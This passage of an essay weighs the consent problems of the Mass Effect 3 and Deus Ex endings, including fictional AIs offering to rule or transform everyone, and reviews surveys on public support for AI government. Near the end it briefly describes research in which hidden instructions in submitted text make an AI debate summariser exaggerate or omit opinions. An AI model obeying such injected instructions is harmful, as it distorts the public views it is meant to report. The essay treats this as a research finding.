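Shepard can object: "You're asking me to change everything...everyone." The Catalyst answers, "Why not?" It has already said that Synthesis is inevitable now that it is known to be possible. Even if that's true, it doesn't give Shepard permission to impose Synthesis, just as the fact that everyone will die eventually doesn't give anyone permission to kill them today. If people are going to choose Synthesis anyway, they can do so individually, and Shepard doesn't need to choose for them.

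### Walker's defence

John Walker, who would later merge Denton with Helios, chose Synthesis when *Mass Effect 3* came out. He defended the choice in Rock Paper Shotgun's *What's Right With Mass Effect 3's Ending*, written before the Extended Cut added its happy epilogue. He said all three games had led him to it. He had watched the geth become a people capable of independent choice, and had encouraged EDI's romance with the ship's pilot, Joker. He saw Synthesis as a uniting step out of a pattern that had repeated for aeons.

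Walker thought the Catalyst was wrong and had lost sight of how evil its actions had become, and he suggested that players who disliked its options might be reacting as the game intended. He chose Synthesis because of what he had seen for himself, which is much better evidence than the Catalyst's promises. It shows that organic and synthetic beings can be good for each other.

But EDI and Joker chose each other, and either could have said no. They also fell in love while EDI was a machine and Joker was human, so their romance suggests that the two kinds can get along without becoming alike. In the same way, a happy couple of different religions is a good reason to welcome mixed marriages, but not to convert everybody to a blend of the two faiths.

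In his own playthrough, Walker sided with the geth without realising that this would wipe out the quarians, and his quarian friend Tali then killed herself. He rightly cites this to show that the player's choices have enormous consequences. It also shows how badly a well-meaning person can misjudge what a decision will do to a whole people.

### Who was asked?

| Ending | Who is killed | Who is changed | Who is ruled, and by whom | Who was asked |
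|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy | The Reapers, the geth, EDI, all other synthetics and usually Shepard | Nobody deliberately, though the blast damages technology that some people rely on | Survivors, by their existing governments | Only Shepard |
| Control | Shepard, in body | Shepard, who becomes an AI | Everyone within the Reapers' reach, by that AI | Only Shepard |
| Synthesis | Shepard | Every living being, organic or synthetic | Nobody, officially | Only Shepard |
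| Refuse | All the advanced civilisations of the time | The harvested, whom the Catalyst stores as Reapers | Later civilisations, by the Catalyst, until one escapes | Only Shepard |

A rule against imposing a fate on people without their consent would forbid all four endings, including Refuse, although Shepard defends it in the name of consent. In the script of the refusal scene in *Mass Effect 3*, Shepard claims to fight for "freedom, mine and everyone's". Some people might share Shepard's wish to die free, but a mother hiding from the Reapers with two small children might prefer almost any of the other endings, and Shepard doesn't ask her. She will probably never know that there was an alternative. Even Liara, Shepard's close companion, apparently never learned that Shepard had declined to use the Crucible. In the message she leaves for later civilisations, she says it "didn't work".

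The Destroy ending kills the geth and EDI, who never agreed to it. If the geth have joined the war, they have accepted a soldier's risk of dying in battle, but they have not given their allies permission to exterminate them. The Reapers may contain the minds of the civilisations they have harvested. If so, Destroy kills those people too, and nobody knows whether they would rather live.

PC Gamer quotes a 2012 petitioner who wrote, "We shouldn't have to sacrifice anything more to watch the Reapers die." Shepard's own death is a sacrifice in the usual sense, but the death of the geth is not, because their lives do not belong to Shepard.

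A vote might not have protected the geth either. Organic voters could have outnumbered them and chosen Destroy, and losing the vote would hardly have given the geth a reason to accept their own extermination. Requiring everyone to agree would have protected the geth, but it would also have let one stubborn person block every plan while the Reapers won the war.

So a player who rejects Synthesis only because nobody consented to it has no reason yet to prefer Destroy. They could argue that changing everyone is worse than killing some people, but most geth would presumably rather be changed than killed. A more promising argument is that Synthesis might take away the survivors' ability to judge for themselves what Shepard did to them. That would matter a great deal if Shepard hopes they will approve later.

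### The excuse of emergency

In his essay on Overthinking It, Perich uses an example to support his view that Shepard has to smash the whole system. He imagines that you have a vision of the future, which you are certain is accurate, in which humanity dies out from overpopulation in a thousand years unless its numbers fall by a billion within the next century. Someone then hands you a button that will kill a billion people. Perich asks whom you could turn to for advice, and what moral code could guide a decision that makes all such codes invalid.

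He is right that few people would know how to cope with such a decision. But his example is less desperate than it sounds, because there is a century to act. You could tell people about the vision and try to convince them to have fewer children, and the population might fall by a billion without anyone being killed. Ordinary morality is useful here, since by its standards you should doubt your vision and look for a less terrible method before pressing the button. Shepard, who has only the enemy commander's word to go on, has even more reason to doubt.

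Shepard has much less time than the person with the button. The Reapers are destroying the fleets outside, and Shepard can't consult the galaxy in the next few minutes. This resembles the surgeon's exception for unconscious patients, who can't be asked either.

An emergency still permits only what it requires. A surgeon may remove an unconscious man's burst appendix, but may not also straighten his nose to improve his looks. Shepard's emergency is the Reaper attack, which all three of the Catalyst's options would stop. Synthesis is also meant to perfect all life and prevent future wars between makers and their machines. The Catalyst says the next such war will come "soon", but it thinks in cycles of 50,000 years, so people could discuss the problem for several centuries first.

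The emergency is a better excuse for Destroy and Control, though not a perfect one for either. Destroy kills the geth, which an emergency can hardly justify if Control would stop the attack without killing them. Control kills only Shepard, who volunteers, but the new ruler's reign will last long after the emergency ends. A player who sincerely believes that Control is a trap, or that the new ruler would become a tyrant, can still use the emergency to justify Destroy. That argument depends on how likely those dangers are, since the geth are certain to die.

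### Would people have agreed?

Another possible excuse is that people would have said yes if Shepard could have asked them. We often reason this way. Someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a bus does not ask permission first, because almost everybody wants to avoid being hit.

Almost everybody in the galaxy also wants the Reapers to stop, so this excuse covers stopping them, but it covers Synthesis much less well. In Uncanny Magazine, Katherine Cross writes that she would find it cool to become a cyborg, but she expects that billions of people would have profound personal, moral and spiritual objections. Her testimony is useful because she likes the idea herself. A quarian who has spent her life in a sealed suit might accept immediately, while a monk who believes that his body is a gift from God might refuse even if it meant his death.

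It is also unclear what people would be agreeing to. A player writing for Game Developer admitted not knowing what Synthesis might mean for the people still alive, and chose it anyway. Doctors have to explain an operation before a patient can properly consent to it, and Shepard couldn't explain the permanent change Synthesis would make to people's bodies.

Most people would probably agree to Synthesis once they understood that the alternative was the harvest. But people will agree to a great deal to avoid death, and the Catalyst, which recommends Synthesis, is also the one threatening to kill them. Shepard is like a negotiator who hands over other people's money to free hostages. We might forgive the negotiator, but we wouldn't conclude that the owners had wanted to spend their money that way. We would also expect the negotiator to choose the cheapest deal that freed everyone, and Control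 seems to take less than Synthesis from anyone who wants to keep their body as it is.

The geth are an even clearer problem for Destroy. They surely would not have agreed to it, except perhaps a few willing to die to save others. Some people might likewise have agreed to Refuse on principle, but a whole galaxy would hardly have done so.

### Would they be glad afterwards?

When Shepard refuses to decide for everyone, the Catalyst points out that Shepard's body already contains synthetic parts and asks, "Can you imagine your life without them?" It seems to be offering another excuse, that Shepard didn't choose the implants but is glad of them now, so everyone else will be glad of Synthesis. Megan Crouse (2015), in Den of Geek's *The First Trilogy's Ending & the Futility of the Hero*, notes that the player has no say in getting the implants at the start of *Mass Effect 2*, although the operation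 doubles as the screen for designing Shepard's face.

Shepard's operation was an emergency because Shepard had died and couldn't be asked. The surgeons could defend it without relying on how Shepard felt later. But most of the people Synthesis would change are alive and have opinions about their bodies.

In *Transforming Others*, the philosopher Dana Howard (2015) examines this kind of excuse, which she calls "You'll be glad I did it" reasoning, for decisions that may change who the other person becomes. She argues that we should reject it, though she finds it tempting.

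Synthesis shows one way it can fail. People's approval is good evidence that a change helped them only if they would have complained had it harmed them. Suppose people approve of good changes 90% of the time and bad ones 20% of the time. If you first thought a change was equally likely to be good or bad, learning that people approved of it should raise your estimate that it was good to about 82%. But if the change makes people contented, so that they would approve 99% of the time whether it was good or bad, their approval should leave your estimate at 50%.

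Nobody knows whether Synthesis works like this, but the krogan leader Wreav may be an example. According to Input, he emails Shepard after the cure to promise an eventual war against humanity. After Synthesis, he seems to give up his plans for revenge.

A defender could object that every upbringing shapes the person who later approves of it. Adults are often glad that their parents made them go to school, and we don't dismiss their gratitude just because school helped form their opinions. But school leaves people able to criticise it, and plenty of them do, so the gratitude of the others is some evidence that their parents chose well. Parents also have a responsibility to make decisions for young children, while Shepard has no such responsibility for billions of adults.

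Even sincere and well-informed approval afterward would not mean that Shepard had permission. If a surgeon operates on a patient despite her refusal, and she wakes up healthier and thanks him, she is forgiving him. He still had no right to operate, and he couldn't have known beforehand that she would forgive him.

Approval after Destroy is misleading for the simpler reason that the geth are dead and cannot give an opinion. Kotaku points out that the epilogue does not mention the casualties the player caused. The storyteller at the end of Refuse is grateful to those who "fought a terrible war so we wouldn't have to". The storyteller's people benefited from the loss but did not suffer it, so their gratitude cannot show that the dead would have accepted it.

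### Does Control do any better?

Control doesn't change anyone's body or mind, so people can decide for themselves whether Shepard treated them badly. The monk can remain as he was, and Wreav can go on hating humanity. If people come to approve of their new guardian, their approval will mean more than it would after Synthesis, although some may only pretend to approve out of fear of the Reapers.

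Control still affects the bodies of some of the dead. The Reapers turn corpses into soldiers called husks, and Control puts Shepard in command of them. Young jokes that people might want to bury their loved ones, and asks whether Shepard could stop animating the bodies. He also finds it creepy that Shepard will watch over everyone, constantly and forever.

Synthesis happens once, but Control continues for as long as the ruler lasts. People born a thousand years later will live under a guardian that neither they nor their ancestors chose, and that they cannot remove. They will at least be able to want to remove it, which may not be true of people after Synthesis. Control takes much less from people than Synthesis does at first, but it could take more over a very long reign, especially if the ruler becomes harsher.

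Control is also the only ending that someone could later undo, at least in part. The deaths in Destroy and Refuse are permanent, and nobody knows how to reverse Synthesis, but the new ruler in Control could give up its power. It could ask the galaxy what to do with the Reapers and follow the answer. That would make Control much more like an emergency measure, though neither the merciful nor the ruthless ruler mentions plans to do this in the epilogue.

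One of Perich's readers on Overthinking It imagined an ending along these lines, in which Shepard controls the Reapers only long enough to make them hand over everything they know about themselves and the civilisations they have harvested. The Reapers would then destroy themselves without harming EDI or the geth. This would still kill any minds inside the Reapers without asking them, but nobody else would die or change, and no guardian would remain.

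The game doesn't offer that ending. A player could choose Control and hope that Shepard does something similar, but the Shepard who makes the plan dies at the controls, and the AI that takes over would have to decide whether to carry it out.

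## Do choices in games match views about real government by AI?

A player who merges JC Denton with Helios may be ready to live under an AI government, or may just think it makes the best ending. A study could test this by asking a large group of players how they want their own country governed and then recording which ending each chooses, but nobody appears to have published one. The nearest evidence comes from psychology studies of moral choices in games, and from surveys of the public by pollsters and political scientists about AI in government.

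### Do players follow their own values?

Players' moral outlook seems to affect what they do in games. For *Mirrored morality* (2012), Weaver and Lewis gave 75 people a questionnaire that measures how much they care about matters such as harm, fairness, loyalty and authority. The participants then played the first act of *Fallout 3*, a role-playing game set after a nuclear war, while the researchers recorded their moral decisions. Most treated the game's characters much as they would treat real people, and their answers to the questionnaire predicted differences in their decisions. Because they answered first, they couldn't have adjusted their answers to justify what they did in the game. But answering questions about morality may have made them more conscientious than people who play at home.

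Players who behaved badly in *Fallout 3* felt guiltier but enjoyed the game no less. Players can therefore enjoy a game while knowingly acting against their own values.

Also in 2012, the media researchers Sven Joeckel, Nicholas Bowman and Leyla Dogruel gave players opportunities to break moral rules. Players who felt strongly about a rule, such as not harming an innocent person, tried very hard to keep it. Those who didn't feel strongly seemed to choose almost at random, to see what would happen.

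If endings work the same way, some players can choose machine rule without believing in it. Suppose 40% of *Deus Ex* players firmly oppose machine rule and the other 60% have no firm view. If that 60% divide evenly among the three endings, Helios gets 20% of the choices even though no player firmly supports machine rule.

Daniel Shafer randomly assigned 83 players to one of three scenarios with a moral choice and found that their moral reasoning was strongly related to what they chose. This fits the other two studies, although some players may have chosen for fun and justified it afterwards.

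These studies mostly examine how players treat individuals, so they are hard to apply to endings about government. Nearly everyone agrees that hurting innocent people is wrong, and a questionnaire can identify those who care about it most. But equally kind people disagree about whether experts should govern, so a player's kindness is a poor predictor of whether they would prefer Helios to Everett.

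The theory behind the questionnaire may also suit sudden decisions better than slow ones. According to *Moral Judgements in Play*, a summary of later research on games, the theory treats moral judgment as more of a gut reaction than a reasoned choice. That seems to fit a player who has a second to decide whether to shoot better than a *Deus Ex* player, who has a whole level to think about who should run the world.

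### Treating the choice as a puzzle

Some players approach a moral choice in a game by looking for whatever gives them the best result under the game's rules. Staines (2023), in *Immersive Sims and Moral Gameplay*, calls these players reactive and distinguishes them from reflective players, who take the ethical situation seriously. The distinction draws on the work of the games scholar Miguel Sicart.

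Staines's example is *Thief: Deadly Shadows*, in which the player is a burglar whose early targets include a small house in a poor district. Players who return later to steal more find a diary beside the chest where the valuables were, showing that the theft hurt the people who live there. Sicart calls the resulting discomfort "ethical cognitive friction", a conflict between what the game requires players to do and what their actions mean. A purely reactive player feels no such discomfort, and Staines writes that robbing the poor matters no more to that player than eating the dots in *Pac-Man*.

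A choice is better evidence of someone's values when it requires effort or sacrifice. When Anna Navarre orders Denton to kill a prisoner in *Deus Ex*, obeying is easy and later earns the player a cash bonus. To protect the man, the player has to kill Navarre, a heavily armed cyborg who explodes when she dies. A player who saves him has probably thought about whether he deserves to live. Choosing Helios is much weaker evidence of a player's views because it is the easiest of the three routes.

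Staines analyses one scene but does not observe players, so his essay doesn't establish how common each kind is. The same person may also change from one kind to the other. In Popular Science's *GameSci* (2012), Weaver explains that people find their morality hard to override the first time they play, but that this may change as they spend longer in the game's world. Players who know how such games work might come to treat moral choices as objectives. If so, a first playthrough would be the best evidence of what someone believes, but BioWare's figures for the endings of *Mass Effect 3* do not separate first playthroughs from later ones.

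A generous act in a game may have a selfish motive. *Fallout 3* keeps a Karma score, which affects how friendly other characters are, and tells players whenever it rises or falls. The Conversation's *Videogames and morality* notes that some players do good deeds just to exploit this system. Others are playing a role. A player who has decided their hero is virtuous will avoid cruelty because it would be out of character. Similarly, a player with a ruthless Shepard might choose Control because that Shepard would want the power.

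Labels can influence players too. *You're Just Gonna Be Nice*, a study of how players use moral choice systems, contrasts *Fable*, which labels some acts as evil, with games that leave players to notice the moral issue. When a game labels an option as good, players may choose it because they want to be the hero, without asking whether they agree with it. The Control ending in *Mass Effect 3* is blue, which could attract players who chose the merciful, blue options throughout the trilogy.

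Curiosity and the wish for a happy ending probably also influence players' choices. A player may merge with Helios because it is the strangest option, or pick Synthesis because they have heard that everybody survives. Players can have these motives alongside political ones, and it is impossible to tell them apart from the final choice alone.

### What people say about real machine rule

Surveys avoid most of these problems because respondents aren't choosing answers to get a better ending. But survey results vary widely, partly because pollsters have asked about very different roles for AI in government.

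In January 2019, the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Spain asked 2,576 adults in eight European countries how they felt about "letting an artificial intelligence make important decisions about the running of the country". Its report, *European Tech Insights 2019*, found that 25% were somewhat or totally in favour. Support ranged from 19% in Portugal to 43% in the Netherlands. The overall figure may be a little low, because the simple average of the eight countries is 29%.

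Two years later, the Center for the Governance of Change's *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021) reported that 51% of Europeans supported giving an algorithm seats in parliament. The survey used a different question from the earlier one, so the results don't establish that support doubled. The 2021 question was about reducing the number of national legislators and giving their seats to an algorithm with "access to your data to maximise your interests". The centre's summary describes this as replacing legislators with algorithms, but under the question's wording, humans could have kept most of the seats.

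The 2021 proposal had at least two attractions that the 2019 one lacked. It included a promise that the algorithm would serve the respondent, and it would reduce the number of politicians, which could appeal to people who disliked them. Support in Spain was 26% for the 2019 proposal and 66% for the 2021 one, while in the United Kingdom it was 31% both times. The 2021 survey covered 2,769 people in 11 countries, including China and the United States. With about 250 people per country, chance alone could shift a national figure by about six points, far too little to explain the difference in Spain. Either opinion there changed greatly in two years, or Spaniards found the second proposal much more appealing.

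More recent American polls have similarly conflicting results. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025), in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, surveyed 5,023 adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2025. Pew recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses, so its sample is among the best available. Respondents could say that AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various areas of life, or that they were not sure. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), 60% opposed any role for AI in deciding how to govern the country, but 70% wanted it to play at least a small role in looking for fraud in government benefits claims. Many Americans are evidently willing to let AI work for the government as long as it does not decide how to govern.

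Support looked much higher when Rasmussen Reports and the campaign website StoppingSocialism.com polled 1,496 likely voters under 40 that autumn. According to the full wording in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025), respondents first read that many Americans are unhappy with their officials and politicians. They were then asked whether, if AI keeps improving, they would support taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI "the authority to control the majority of public policy decisions". Of the respondents, 41% were in favour and 49% against.

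Another question in the Rasmussen poll closely resembles the Control ending of *Mass Effect 3*. It proposed giving an advanced AI command of all the world's largest militaries to reduce deaths in war, and 35% of respondents were in favour. On a separate question, 36% would let an AI determine people's rights, including freedom of speech and religion. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute, an advocacy group, calls the results "stunning" in Rasmussen Reports' *41% of young voters would give artificial intelligence government power*.

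The results are less surprising given how the questions were worded. Each question describes a problem with the present arrangement and offers an AI as the only remedy. Respondents could not say they wanted better politicians, just as no ending of *Deus Ex* lets Denton hand power to an elected government.

Just mentioning an AI alternative may also make people more critical of the humans who now make decisions. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a study in which people judged how likely they were to face discrimination from human recruiters or from AI. Florian Stoeckel, one of the researchers, suggests that once people can imagine an AI making the decision, they may start to question whether a human should. The study was about hiring, but players are invited to make the same comparison when Helios tells Denton that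 human ambition corrupts government.

### Trusting an AI without wanting it to rule

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% of people surveyed trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked higher for trust than chatbots. The index is based on seven rounds of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries.

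Fewer people think an AI would actually govern better. Zarinah Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, reports that 37% of respondents thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. According to the project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, agreement rose slightly in each survey round between March and August 2025. In the ninth round, agreement was still about the same, at 36.6%.

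In that round, the Collective Intelligence Project also offered 1,103 people in 69 countries several ways of handling decisions in their community. Only 3.7% wanted an AI to decide on their behalf, while 49.7% wanted to decide for themselves with an AI helping them understand the issues.

Most people who thought an AI could decide better than their representatives still didn't want it to decide for them. Even if all of the 3.7% who wanted an AI to decide were among the 36.6% who thought it could decide better, they would make up only about a tenth of that group. The comparison is imperfect because community decisions are more local than the matters national politicians handle, and someone might want a say about a local park but be content to leave trade policy to an AI.

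Only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them, compared with 3.7% who wanted an AI to. Most respondents disliked handing over the decision to anyone, human or machine, so they would presumably reject Everett's secret committee as well as Helios.

The Collective Intelligence Project warns that the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67% were under 35. Such a young, online group might be expected to welcome AI, which makes the 3.7% more surprising.

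### A human with an AI, or an AI alone?

*Deus Ex* offers rule by a man merged with an AI, which people might find more acceptable than rule by an AI alone. The closest experiment suggests that human involvement does make AI rule more acceptable. In April 2019, Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, randomly gave 572 members of a German online panel one of three descriptions of how the European Union might set its annual budget. In the first, EU politicians decided, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone. In the third, an AI proposed decisions and politicians passed them. All participants saw the same chart of how the money would be spent.

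They then rated the arrangement on five-point scales. The table shows how the two AI arrangements scored compared with politicians alone:

| What people rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whether citizens have a say | 0.49 lower | 0.26 lower |
| Whether the process is fair and appropriate | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |
| Whether it will achieve the budget's goals | 0.22 lower | No clear difference |
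| Whether they accept the decision | 0.35 lower | No clear difference |

Respondents rated an AI that decided alone below politicians on every measure. Adding politicians to the process closed most of the gap, but respondents still thought citizens had less of a say. The existing system, with politicians alone, also scored only 1.9 out of 5 on that measure. All these differences are modest, and the panel was made up of volunteers, 59% of whom had been through higher education. The survey was also done before most people had used a chatbot, so the size of the gaps may have changed.

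Later research also found that people preferred AI in a supporting role. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets and colleagues, 2024) reports three studies in the United Kingdom in which people preferred AI to give advice and wanted it to have considerably less weight than politicians, citizens or human experts. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites research from the same year in which more than 60% approved of giving politicians 75% of the weight and AI 25%.

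Real elections have provided very little evidence so far. In Tama City, Japan, a candidacy promoted an "AI mayor", and Gudiño-Rosero notes that its votes fell over time. Votes in an election are stronger evidence than answers to a hypothetical question, but people vote against candidates for many reasons, and results from one city don't establish how people elsewhere would vote.

Support for partnerships between humans and AI in government doesn't show that people would prefer Denton's merger with Helios to Helios alone. The humans in these partnerships hold office through a political process that voters can influence, and they can reject the AI's proposals. Denton holds no elected office, and once he has merged with Helios, no separate human can reject its decisions. The merger might reassure people who like the partnerships because a human understands human needs, but it offers nothing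 to people who like them because elected politicians stay in charge.

An experiment could separate these explanations by adding a fourth description, in which an AI shares power with one unelected person. No survey discussed here, including Starke and Lünich's, contained such a description, so the public's view of a merged ruler is still largely unknown.

### Do people separate good results from fair procedure?

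The ninth Global Dialogue shows that many people can suppose an AI would govern well and still question its right to govern. Respondents considered several kinds of decision on the assumption that AI would make them more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8% said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence.

Respondents' reasons seem to be more about how a decision is made than about its results. In every demographic group the Collective Intelligence Project measured, at least 45% agreed that humans should make the decision because it affects them, whereas the AI "is not affected at all". This objection differs from the worry that the AI might make mistakes.

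It also suggests why some people might prefer the merger. Denton is human and might still care what happens to people. But he would no longer wait for a hospital bed or pay taxes as ordinary citizens do, so most of the effects of his decisions would still fall on others.

Some respondents may not have fully accepted the assumption about accuracy, and may have said "never" partly because they still expected mistakes. The 65.8% therefore probably overestimates how many people object purely to the procedure.

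Starke and Lünich found signs of a similar confusion in the other direction. Their participants all saw the same budget, but those who read that an AI had decided alone thought the budget less likely to achieve its goals. They may have expected an AI to be worse at carrying out the plan, but they may also have disliked how the decision was made and let this affect their view of the results.

*Artificial Intelligence in Government: Why People Feel They Lose Control* (2025) reports a later experiment that compared reactions to government tasks handled by human officials alone with reactions to tasks in which AI helped. People who read about the benefits of using AI for routine work trusted the government somewhat more but felt less in control. When other participants read about the problems of handing decisions to an AI, their trust fell below the level for human officials.

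Players who accept Helios or Synthesis have heard much more about the benefits than about the loss of control. If players react like the people in this experiment, a speech from somebody who had lost an appeal against Helios might change many of their choices.

### What the questions ask people to assume

Some of these surveys already resemble games, because they ask people to accept a promise about the AI:

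| Source | What respondents were judging | What the question told them to assume | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for the Governance of Change, 2019 | AI making important national decisions | Nothing about how well it works | 25% in favour |
| Center for the Governance of Change, 2021 | AI taking some seats in parliament | It would maximise their interests | 51% in favour |
| Pew, 2025 | Any AI role in decisions about governing the country | Nothing about how well it works | 60% against |
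| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | AI controlling most public policy | AI continues to improve | 41% in favour |
| Collective Intelligence Project, ninth round | AI deciding the rules everyone lives under | It decides more accurately than people | 65.8% say never |

The evidence that promises increase support is mixed. The 2021 question attracted twice as many people as the 2019 one, but about two thirds of the Collective Intelligence Project's respondents refused despite a strong promise. The type of promise may matter, because an algorithm that decides accurately could still decide against you, unlike one that maximises your interests. The surveys also covered different people and different amounts of power, so the table can't show how much any single promise affected support.

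The 17% figure for players who chose Control in *Mass Effect 3* doesn't belong in this table because their options included saving Shepard's life and wiping out the geth. No public poll has included comparable options.

### What games settle in advance

The writers of a game can make an AI well-meaning within the story, while survey researchers can only ask people to imagine that it is. Helios has whatever motives Ion Storm gave it. Players may still suspect a trick, as believers in the indoctrination theory did, but the game's writers know whether there is one. No author has settled the intentions of a real AI, and the people who build it may not know them.

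A real AI also has an owner. In the Global Dialogues, 55% of people trusted AI chatbots, but only about 34% trusted the companies that make them. Helios has escaped Bob Page's control by the time it makes its offer, so players can judge the machine without trusting the businessman who built it. Someone asked to accept a real AI government would want to know which company could change its instructions, and might refuse for that reason alone.

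Because of these differences, the same person could reasonably choose Helios and oppose a real AI government. For example, a player might accept an AI ruler only if she were at least 95% sure that it would treat people well. In the game, she might believe what Helios tells her, put the chance at 98% and merge with it. If a pollster later asked her about a real AI government, she might apply the same standard but put the chance at 20% and say no. Similarly, John Walker accepted a benevolent dictatorship in *Deus Ex* only because it was a fantasy.

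In Deus Ex, players who believe everything Helios promises and still reject its offer to govern reveal more about their principles than players who accept it. They are hard to identify, because other players may reject Helios out of distrust or because they liked Tracer Tong, who proposes a different ending.

A game's writers also decide whether the AI's powers work. In *Invisible War*, Helios can learn what everyone on Earth thinks, and the player doesn't have to wonder whether it has misunderstood them. Real systems are much less advanced. Gudiño-Rosero used data from volunteers who had chosen between random pairs of policies from a list of 67 proposed by the two main candidates in Brazil's 2022 presidential election. He adapted several language models to predict each person's choices between pairs the models had not seen. The models did better than a simple rule that left-wing people always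 prefer the left-wing candidate's proposals and right-wing people the right-wing candidate's.

This result is useful because it shows that such models can pick up opinions that don't follow party lines. But guessing someone's preferences better than a crude rule does is very different from knowing their mind. Gudiño-Rosero also studied attacks in which people hide instructions in the text they submit to an AI summarising a public debate. These instructions can make the AI exaggerate some opinions or leave others out, whereas nobody in *Invisible War* gains extra influence over Helios by wording their thoughts cleverly.

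The closing scenes give players a third kind of certainty, because they show what happened after the choice and players generally take them as true. In *Mass Effect 3*, a player who picks Synthesis sees the Reapers helping to rebuild and knows within minutes that they have kept the peace so far. People under a real AI government would have to judge it over many years, without being shown the outcome.

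Unlike players who watch a game's closing scene, Starke and Lünich's participants never learned how the decision turned out. They saw only how the European Union planned to spend its money, and they guessed that the AI would do worse than politicians. Researchers could repeat the experiment and tell everyone how the budget had turned out a year later, with the same good results in each version. If people then accepted the AI's decision as readily as the politicians', their main worry was probably about results. If they still accepted it less, they probably also cared about who had decided.
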